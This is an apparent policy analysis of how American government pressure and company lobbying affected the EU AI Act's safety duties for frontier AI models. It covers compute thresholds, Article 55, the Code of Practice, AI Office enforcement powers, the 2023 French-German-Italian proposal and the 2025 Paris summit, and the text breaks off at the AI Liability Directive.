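# The effect of American pressure on the EU's safety obligations for frontier AI

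## The EU's duties for the most advanced AI models and how they could be weakened

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, but Chapter V puts duties on the companies that develop large, broadly capable AI models, such as those that power ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The duties are heavier for companies whose models are advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. Most of these companies are American, and they have to comply when they offer a model in the EU, wherever they trained it.

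The US government, US companies, and some European governments and firms were already objecting to these duties before any of them applied. Since then, the EU has settled the details of the duties, postponed other parts of the Act and begun enforcement with a small staff. Assessing how much of this resulted from American pressure starts with the duties the EU first enacted.

### Which models the law covers

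The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many products. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The full definition appears in *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces and explains the Act.

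The AI Office, the department of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises these models, has set a measurable test for "a wide range". According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the Office looks for more than 10²³ floating-point operations of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text.

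Some general-purpose models also carry systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. The harm may be to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the Commission's examples, which include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

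The European Commission's text of *Article 51* puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers). Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach that threshold in under twelve days. This is ordinary for a company that can fill a data centre, but beyond the reach of a university department. In its questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" were developing such models, but that this might change.

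The threshold creates only a presumption. A company whose model is above it may argue that the model's actual capabilities do not justify the label, as the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement.

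Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. If the Commission discovers a model it was not notified about, it may designate the model anyway. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the article with the latest amendments marked.

Article 51 also lets the Commission change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the Act itself. The stated purpose is to keep pace with technology, since better algorithms can produce a more capable model from less computation. But the Commission could also use this power to remove models from the presumption by raising the threshold. At 10²⁶, a model would need ten times as much training compute before the label applied automatically.

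### What the developers must do

The Act calls a developer that places a model on the market a "provider". Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, every provider of a general-purpose model has four duties. It must keep technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to have an authorised representative inside it.

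These are mostly duties to write things down. The safety duties are in *Article 55*, which applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, selling it or using it;
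- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

All four systemic-risk duties are broad. Article 55 does not specify how many tests are enough, which risks a company may accept, or how many days count as undue delay. A developer could run a week of automated tests and claim to have evaluated its model, and a regulator relying on the article alone could do little more than argue that the tests fell short of the state of the art. Much of the law's practical force therefore depends on a more detailed supporting text.

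Outsiders will also see little of what companies submit, because the Act's confidentiality rules cover information that authorities obtain under Article 55, including trade secrets. Anyone checking whether a company has met its duties has to rely largely on what the company publishes and what the Commission chooses to announce.

### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May, so the code came about ten weeks late. Independent experts wrote it, with companies, civil society groups and academics taking part. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties in Article 53. The safety and security chapter covers those in Article 55. Under it, each company writes a general risk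 policy (the Framework) and a report on each model (the Model Report).

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still evaluate its models, mitigate systemic risks, report incidents and secure its systems. Article 55 requires it to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting these duties. A company that refuses to sign has therefore declined one route to compliance, and it is misleading to say that it has rejected the EU's AI safety rules.

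The Commission can still examine a company that has signed the Code and conclude that it has broken the law. Under Article 55, companies can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have judged the Code adequate for that purpose. But only compliance with a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, creates a legal presumption that a company has met the duties the standard covers.

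The Commission promises companies that sign the Code less administrative burden and more legal certainty. Under its guidelines, companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and will have to supply more detail, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code.

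The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, so a company that helped to block the Code risked getting rules it liked less. Under Article 56(6), the Commission may formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Act does not specify what that would mean for a company that never signed.

### What the AI Office can do to a company

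The Commission legally holds the enforcement powers, and the AI Office exercises them. These powers range from asking questions to taking a model off the market.

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Article 91, it may demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to draw up, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must include its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline for answering, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

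If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, mitigate a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which sets out the duties for models with systemic risk. To order mitigation of a systemic risk, the Commission has to use a separate power, which applies only when an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets no such condition for restricting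 or withdrawing a model, though doing this to a major model without testing it first would be hard to defend as proportionate. In practice, then, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can order a safety fix, and it needs people who can test a frontier model to carry out that evaluation.

The Commission can enforce all of this with fines. Article 101 caps them at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure only matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The same cap applies to companies that withhold information or refuse access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for these failures, but it does not appear in Article 101. The Commission can also fine a company for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act, so it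 can punish a violation of Article 55 without first requesting a measure under Article 93.

Enforcement takes time. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice may then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. At each earlier step, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If, during the dialogue over corrective measures, the company offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct. How firm such a deal is depends on what the company promised.

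### The original calendar

The Act staggered the duties and the powers.

| Date | What begins | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties under Articles 53 and 55, for models released from this date | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to request information, evaluate models, request measures and impose fines | Article 113, general date and exception for Article 101 |
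| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before 2 August 2025 to comply | Article 111(3) |

The middle row follows from a gap in *Article 113*. That article applies Chapter V and the chapter on penalties, except Article 101, from August 2025. It does not mention the chapter that contains Articles 91 to 93, so the powers in those articles fell under the Act's general starting date a year later.

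For twelve months, developers had legal duties that no one could enforce. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls this a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office on meeting the standard. Anyone who wanted the duties weakened also knew when enforcement would begin and had a year to argue for changes. The enforcement powers did take effect on 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security reported.

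### Three ways to weaken the duties

A law of this kind can lose force through softer text, through later dates, or through less capacity or will to enforce it.

The most familiar way to weaken the duties is to soften their text. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, could amend Article 55, but they would have to do so in public, and anyone who compared the versions would see the change. The Commission could raise the compute threshold by delegated act, which attracts less notice. The Code is easier still to change, because its detail never needed a vote of the legislature. If its drafters removed a requirement for outside experts to test a model before release, companies would have less to do even though Article 55 stayed the same. Not every cut weakens the duties, since a shorter text can be clearer and easier to enforce, so each change should be judged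 by what a company no longer has to do.

Postponing enforcement would leave every duty intact but delay its practical effect. If the EU moved the start of the fining power from August 2026 to August 2028, a developer could ignore its duties for two more years without risking a fine, long enough for several generations of models. Changing the official date requires a change in the law, but enforcement might be delayed without one. Articles 92 and 101 both call on the Commission to adopt detailed procedural rules, and slow work on those could hold up cases even if the official date stayed the same.

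The duties could weaken without any legal act if the Commission had less capacity or will to enforce them. Suppose the AI Office learned that a company had released a model without a proper risk assessment but, with trade talks under way in Washington, sent no request for information. Nothing in the Act would prevent this, because Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 all say that the Commission "may" act. A staff shortage could lead to the same inaction without any political motive. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and the pool of outside evaluators as even smaller.

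Weak enforcement is also the hardest of the three to prove. Anyone can compare drafts and amending laws, but a case that the Commission never opened leaves almost no trace. An absence of early fines is also weak evidence. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but issued no fines in the first year of those early cases. A slow start to AI enforcement could therefore reflect either American pressure or the Commission's normal pace.

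### High-risk rules and systemic-risk duties

The Act's systemic-risk duties for advanced models are separate from its high-risk rules, though press reports often confuse the two. The high-risk rules cover AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring or medical devices, so even a fairly simple program can be high-risk if it decides who gets a job interview. The systemic-risk duties depend on a model's capabilities, regardless of how it is used. National authorities do much of the enforcement for AI systems, while the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

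The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers split it from a larger package and rushed it through so that the new high-risk deadlines would take effect before the old one arrived. Christoph, writing during the negotiations, noted that the high-risk delay did not directly touch the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. A headline such as "EU delays AI rules" can therefore be true of hiring software but not of frontier models, and treating the high-risk delay as a retreat on frontier safety overstates what American or any other pressure achieved.

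### Two American channels

"American pressure" also covers two things. Government pressure means letters, speeches, diplomatic demands and tariff threats from the US government. Company lobbying means US firms and their trade associations making their own case to EU institutions. A government can tie AI rules to unrelated matters, such as car exports or defence, while a company can offer or withhold its signature on the Code, or delay a product in Europe.

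Model providers and the US government also have different standing. Article 56 gives providers a recognised part in drawing up a code of practice, since they will have to follow it. A company that argued for looser wording during the drafting was using a role the law gave it, while the US government had no such role.

The channels can overlap. A company may ask Washington to take up its complaint, and Washington may do so for its own reasons. US companies do not all want the same thing, and European companies and governments have made many of the same demands as the Americans. If the EU gave way to a demand that came from all of them at once, the sequence of events alone would not show whose pressure it was responding to.

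## The 2023 French, German and Italian proposal to avoid binding rules

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy asked the EU to drop its plan for binding rules on the most capable AI models and let developers regulate themselves under codes of conduct. Joe Biden was still US president, so the proposal shows how far European governments would go to avoid binding rules before the second Trump administration could have influenced them. But the US government and US companies were already lobbying on the AI Act throughout that year.

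### From Parliament's demand to the walkout

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use, banning a few applications and putting strict rules on others. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, could serve almost any use, and lawmakers disagreed about where it belonged. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports in its investigation *Byte by byte* that Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed in March 2023 to treat such systems as high-risk by default.

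By June, Parliament had settled on a narrower proposal, draft Article 28b, which set separate duties for developers of "foundation models", which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Developers would have to account to the authorities for foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Those whose models generate text or images would also have to disclose that the content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

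Parliament, the Council and the Commission then took their three versions of the Act into trilogues, the closed three-way meetings that settle EU laws. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency and had to find a text that Parliament and the other governments would accept. On 17 October it circulated a three-tier plan, which the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) summarises. All foundation models would have transparency duties. "Very capable" models, identified by their training compute, and general-purpose systems with very large numbers of users would have additional duties. For the very capable models, negotiators were considering regular testing by outsiders and independent audits.

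Spain added an enforcement plan on 7 November. The Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties for foundation models, and it could require developers to give it access to a model, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

The talks broke down three days later. France and Germany wanted the approach to foundation models withdrawn, according to *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. This left Spain without a clear mandate to negotiate, and Parliament's representatives left the room together, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, told IAPP that he would have put the chance of a law that Friday at "maybe 0% or 10%".

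### What the three governments proposed

France, Germany and Italy circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), on 18 November. It is a "non-paper", an informal diplomatic text that binds nobody. The three governments welcomed a comprehensive AI law but argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications rather than in the technology itself. They therefore wanted the law to regulate general-purpose systems that people can put to specific uses. For the underlying models, they opposed what they called untested norms and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

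The proposal would require each developer only to write a model card and make it available. The card would explain how the model worked, what it could do and what its limits were. The governments took their examples of its contents from existing industry practice. These were the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming (adversarial testing). A governance body could help to develop guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report other developers' breaches to it.

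The three governments proposed no sanctions at first. After an observation period of unspecified length, the EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the code's transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches, but it would have to carry out an impact assessment first. These later sanctions would apply only to failures of transparency, so a developer could have published an accurate model card showing that its model gave useful help with cyber attacks, then released the model unchanged without being sanctioned under the proposal.

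The governments also rejected any two-tier approach. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that they did not want a code that bound only the large providers, most of them American. A tier for the most capable models would have applied mainly to their own companies' American competitors. The Future Society, a research organisation cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, estimated that the top tier would include about ten providers, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. But the governments hoped that European firms would soon build models of the same class, and the rules for that tier would then apply to them too.

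### The December bargain

Reuters expected the joint paper to speed up the negotiations, in a report published by Euronews as *EU AI Act* (2023). But Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, called the paper a U-turn in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* and thought that compromise was receding. Parliament rejected the proposal, and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the Council was not expected to find a qualified majority for statutory rules without France, Germany and Italy. A qualified majority requires 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the EU's population. The three countries have nearly half the EU's population, but a blocking minority needs four governments, so they were one short of a formal veto.

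The Commission had proposed a compromise on 19 November, the day after the joint paper. It kept a tiered approach, now applied to general-purpose AI, and added codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Benifei had mentioned a similar possibility on 15 November, when he said that the institutions might break the deadlock by leaving the rules out of the text and delegating them to a new AI body and to implementing acts. Agence Europe also quotes him as saying that delegation was "not the desired scenario".

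France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach as the member states' ambassadors prepared to meet on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The last trilogue of the year opened on 6 December, and the negotiators had provisional terms by early the next morning. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that the Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk, and every developer of general-purpose AI would publish a detailed summary of its training content. The rules on law enforcement then held up the rest of the deal.

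The law as adopted differs from the joint paper on almost every point.

| The governments' proposal | The AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Codes of conduct take the place of legal duties for models | Binding duties apply, and a voluntary code is one way to show compliance |
| Every developer publishes a model card | Developers document their models for the authorities, inform companies that build on them and publish a training summary |
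| No second tier | Models with systemic risk carry extra duties on evaluation, mitigation, incidents and security |
| A governance body may check model cards | The AI Office may demand information, test models and restrict their sale |
| No sanctions at first, and later only for repeated breaches of transparency | Fines for intentional or negligent breaches, from a year after the duties begin |

The three governments got part of what they wanted, because a code became central to the system, but it did not replace legal duties. The year between the first duties and the first possible fine also partly resembles the observation period they proposed. However, the Act fixed a date for the fines and did not make them depend on repeated breaches or a new impact assessment.

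The open-source exemption is a clearer gain. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an academic analysis of the Act, reports that Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied for broad exceptions for open-source models, and it attributes the exceptions in the final draft largely to the three governments. The joint paper does not ask for these exceptions, so the governments must have pressed for them elsewhere. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) also describes President Emmanuel Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions for providers such as Mistral. But the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so it left the safety duties for the most advanced models intact.

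Mistral's best-known model in 2023 was also well below the threshold for those duties. It had seven billion parameters, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model would therefore have needed about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, far more text than developers then used. France had opposed the second tier in principle, but Mistral, the company it most wanted to protect, could accept the tier for the time being without having to meet its duties.

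### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the fear of falling behind

Mistral launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. It had eighteen employees when Corporate Europe Observatory described it as France's hope for a European ChatGPT. Mistral complained that a small company would have to bear compliance costs that Google could easily absorb.

The complaint was open to challenge. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) reviewed a list of possible disclosures and judged that most would cost very little, because developers already had the information. They asked companies that disagreed to name the items they found onerous. However, the researchers left out legal costs and said they could not confidently estimate the cost of the heavier duties for high-impact models, though they expected it to be small compared with the cost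 of building such a model.

Germany's argument was about competitiveness. Its economy minister, Robert Habeck, met French and Italian officials and industry representatives in October, then called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that included general-purpose AI, as the campaigner Bram Vranken recounts in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications, not technology, if it wanted to play in the "top AI league", according to DailyAI.

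Aleph Alpha, the German developer that Berlin hoped to protect, had publicly asked for something different from what the joint paper proposed. On 24 October it signed the European AI Forum statement with two other companies, Lengoo and Nyonic. The signatories objected to using compute to define tiers, though not to tiers themselves. They argued that the number of operations does not measure risk and that any fixed threshold would need constant updating. They wanted to divide models by openness instead. Developers that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have few further duties. Developers of closed models would have to let vetted outsiders test them before release, manage systemic risks and undergo independent audits afterwards.

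This was much stricter on closed models from companies such as OpenAI than anything the three governments proposed. It would also have suited European companies that released their models openly, so it is hardly evidence of disinterest. But in November the German government went further in opposing binding rules than Aleph Alpha, the country's leading AI company, had publicly asked a few weeks before. The company may have told ministers something different in private.

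European business was split as well. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, opposed a two-tier approach, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized companies, wanted requirements on foundation models. Small firms that build on another company's model have good reason to want its developer to carry some of the legal burden, because they have little bargaining power to demand safety information by contract.

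### Cédric O and Mistral's American partners

Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was a co-founding adviser to Mistral and ran its EU relations from a Brussels office that opened in the summer of 2023. He wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. With René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, he started an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and a productivity gap with the United States. Vranken credits him with a key role in turning the French government against the rules and says Macron was known to listen to him. O also sat on a French government committee on AI with Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's founders, and representatives of Google and Meta.

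Mistral had other American connections through its founders, who had worked for Google and Meta, and through Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google and an opponent of EU regulation of AI, who was one of its main investors. Aleph Alpha used American suppliers, including Nvidia and Oracle, and had taken money from Hewlett Packard. In February 2024, weeks after the trilogue, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included an investment of about €15 million and put Mistral's models on Microsoft's cloud service. France had defended Mistral as a European alternative to companies like Microsoft.

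Microsoft's investment in Mistral shows that the two companies' commercial interests could align, since Microsoft sells access to other developers' models and gains when those developers face fewer obligations. It does not show that Mistral was speaking for Microsoft in November 2023. The investment came after the EU reached political agreement on the rules in December, it was small compared with the €105 million Mistral raised in its first funding round, and Mistral had its own reasons to resist the rules. No messages or payments from before the agreement that would show an arrangement between the companies have become public.

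On the day of the December trilogue, Corporate Europe Observatory published *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, which attributed the three governments' turnaround to intense lobbying by Big Tech. It reported that companies and trade associations accounted for 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. But those meetings were with the Commission, which wanted tiered rules, and the industry total is not limited to American companies. Papers that the group obtained from the Swedish government are better evidence, because they show that Google and Microsoft sent their proposals directly to member states. This makes it plausible that the companies influenced the French and German governments, but the papers don't show that lobbying changed either government's position.

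### What Washington and US companies wanted

The US government had commented on the draft since at least October 2022, when it sent the EU its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022), which praised the EU's "thoughtful architecture" before setting out US concerns. By May 2023 the administration was divided. According to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Risks Divide Biden Administration Over EU’s AI Rules* (2023), some officials at the White House and the Commerce Department supported the EU's strong measures for products such as ChatGPT, while national security officials and some in the State Department feared the measures would put the United States at a disadvantage. Secretary of State Antony Blinken objected to several of Parliament's proposals when he met Commission officials in Sweden at the end of that month.

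Bloomberg later obtained a State Department analysis of Parliament's text. *EU’s AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (The Next Web, 6 October 2023) summarises Bloomberg's findings, and *EU’s AI policy will only benefit ‘Big Tech’, US warns*, a reprint in the Borneo Bulletin, gives a fuller account. US officials warned that the law would favour companies able to pay for compliance, that some of its terms were vague, and that jobs and investment might leave Europe. They wanted the rules to cover how models are used, not how they are developed, and attached line-by-line edits. The State Department and the Commission declined to comment, so the public evidence for the analysis comes only from Bloomberg's documents and unnamed sources.

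The three governments made the same argument about use six weeks later. They could have taken it from Washington or, just as easily, from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which already regulated AI by its applications. One of Bloomberg's sources described the American comments as cooperative and said that some EU countries had raised the same concerns. Neither report mentions tariffs or any other penalty for ignoring the advice.

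US companies had been making this argument for longer. Perrigo reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that OpenAI sent EU officials a white paper in September 2022 arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. The company also opposed an amendment that could have classed its generative systems as high-risk. Parliament's text of June 2023 left out both the amendment and the idea that general-purpose systems are inherently high-risk. OpenAI got what it had asked for, but right-wing members of Parliament had also objected to the high-risk label. The company said it had commented at policymakers' request.

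OpenAI continued lobbying in 2023. It demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission in March, and in May its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

The companies disagreed about the tiers that Spain proposed in October. Microsoft wanted duties only for the most capable models. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) warned against a multi-tier system and argued that compute was a poor measure of risk, because two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in how carefully their developers tested them. If the EU insisted on an additional tier, Google wanted it defined by performance tests, similar to crash tests for cars, with voluntary codes to supply the details. The adopted law partly matched this request,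 since it uses capability as its criterion and compute as a presumption. It also includes the code of practice that Google had suggested for advanced models, but backs it with binding duties.

The American requests most closely match what was dropped from the Act on external testing. Google called mandatory external testing before and after release unworkable. Microsoft asked the member states to delete references to independent experts from Parliament's text. In August 2023 the US government suggested that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Politico. Article 55 as adopted requires adversarial testing but does not require anyone outside the company to do it. Pressure from the three governments does not fully explain this change, since they had opposed the duties as a whole rather than this detail, and Aleph Alpha had supported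 outside testing for closed models. This is the 2023 change most likely to owe something to American lobbying, though there is no proof because the negotiations were closed.

### Why the three governments mostly failed

France, Germany and Italy could obstruct an agreement in the Council, but they could not settle the law's text without Parliament, which had equal power over it and would not give up binding rules. The three governments also wanted an AI Act. If the talks had collapsed over foundation models, the parts of the law they supported would have been at risk too.

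A tight deadline favoured a compromise. European elections were due in June 2024, and Tudorache called 6 December the last date for a deal. Benifei also wanted the EU to take its own position quickly, because Biden had just issued an executive order on AI, Britain had held a safety summit and the G7 had agreed a code of conduct. In this respect, American policy was encouraging the EU to legislate. Stanford CRFM's proposed compromise between the EU negotiators borrowed directly from Biden's order in requiring developers of high-impact models to report red-teaming results to the AI Office.

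The Commission's compromise also made it easier for the three governments to accept binding rules. They could point to a code of practice, a lighter regime for open-source models and a threshold well above anything Mistral had built. It is uncertain how much each of these mattered, because the negotiators met in private.

France, Germany and Italy asked for larger concessions than the Americans are known to have sought. They wanted no statutory safety duties for any model and no fines at the start, whereas Microsoft accepted duties for the most capable models and the State Department sent edits to Parliament's text. The governments of the EU's three most populous countries wanted to avoid binding rules while Washington was still divided over them, so a later European concession on the same points is not in itself evidence of pressure from Trump. However, their opposition was not enough to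 remove the duties in 2023. When similar demands had more success in later years, either European support for them had grown, as the calls for delay in 2025 suggest, or another factor had contributed.

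## The American attack on European AI rules at the February 2025 Paris summit

Donald Trump returned to the White House on 20 January 2025. Three weeks later his vice president, JD Vance, criticised European technology regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris, in front of several of the leaders responsible for it. That evening the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The timing made it look as if the Commission had given in to American pressure.

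### What Vance said about European law and AI safety

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he criticised two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, for its rules on taking down content and policing misinformation, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for the compliance costs it puts on smaller firms. He did not mention the AI Act, general-purpose models, systemic risk or the Code of Practice, which experts were then drafting. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) includes the AI Act among his targets, but the transcript does not support this.

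His broader complaint did cover AI rules. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he asked for international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it. He also said that some foreign governments were reportedly considering "tightening the screws" on US technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". A future AI Act fine on Google or OpenAI would fit this description, but so would a digital tax or an antitrust ruling. He set no deadline and named no penalty, and he invited other countries to copy the American approach only if it suited them. The speech did not make clear which duty the EU would have to change to satisfy him.

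Vance began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He later said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He argued that large incumbents are often the ones asking for safety regulation, and that governments should ask whether such rules serve the public or the incumbent. Near the end he added that not all safety concerns "go out the window". The only dangers he described at any length were authoritarian governments stealing or misusing AI. He did not discuss whether developers should test their own models for dangerous capabilities, which is the main subject of Article 55.

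His argument about incumbents also fits the systemic-risk duties poorly. The compute threshold exempts most small developers and covers the largest, several of which had lobbied against parts of the rules in 2023. The argument would be stronger if the threshold were low enough to cover start-ups.

### The unsigned declaration and the threat of tariffs

Nover reports that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's closing declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while China, India and France did. Vance's speech is the clearest public statement of the American position. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reports that he refused to sign and called content moderation "authoritarian censorship". Vance objected to regulation itself, whereas the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.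 The declaration was not binding, so their refusal had no legal effect on the AI Act.

The administration became more specific about penalties on 21 February, when Trump sent his trade and finance officials a memorandum titled *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion and Unfair Fines* (White House, 2025). It commits the administration to respond with tariffs and other measures when a foreign government imposes a fine, tax or other burden on American companies that is discriminatory, disproportionate or designed to transfer money or intellectual property abroad. Its instructions start with digital services taxes in countries such as France, Italy and the United Kingdom, but officials must also identify other foreign rules that put US companies at a disadvantage and investigate whether EU or British rules lead American companies to restrict speech.

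The memorandum's terms are broad enough to cover AI and the AI Act, though it names neither. It directs officials to consider any foreign regulation that could inhibit the "growth or intended operation" of US companies. The administration could easily call a large fine on a model developer disproportionate. It could just as easily object to a demand for access to a model's source code, because the memorandum also covers policies that could put intellectual property at risk.

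In February 2025 this threat concerned future enforcement, since the Commission could not fine a model developer until August 2026. But it gave the Commission reason to expect that enforcing the Act against an American company might cost European exporters money. The memorandum also ordered the US Trade Representative to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that harmed them, which gave them a formal way to turn their complaints into government pressure.

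### European leaders had already turned towards simplification

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the summit with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and focused it on innovation and investment. Vance endorsed Macron's emphasis on opportunity, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). On 10 February, the day before Vance spoke, Macron said that Europe would simplify its rules and had to get back in step with the rest of the world. He had already taken a similar position in 2023, when he opposed binding duties for AI models.

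Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for investment in AI. She also promised to "cut red tape", which Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* connects to the Commission's wider shift towards deregulation. But in the same speech she defended the AI Act as a single set of safe rules instead of 27 national ones.

The Commission had also been interested in simplification before the speech. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, wrote a report for the Commission that blamed regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness. By January 2025 the Commission had promised to act on the report, and industry groups welcomed that promise in a joint statement published by MedTech Europe (2025). On 17 January, eight digital industry associations complained to the Commission about the AI Act's complexity and short deadlines,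 according to Agence Europe's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act’s “overly complex” implementation risks penalising EU*.

This doesn't rule out American influence on the leaders' tone, since Trump had won the election in November 2024 and European officials had months to prepare for him. But Vance was urging Macron and von der Leyen to move in a direction they had already taken.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have done

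The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm caused by AI. In most such cases a claimant has to prove that the defendant was at fault, that damage occurred and that the fault caused the damage. Proving the cause is difficult when the claimant cannot inspect the system that made the decision.

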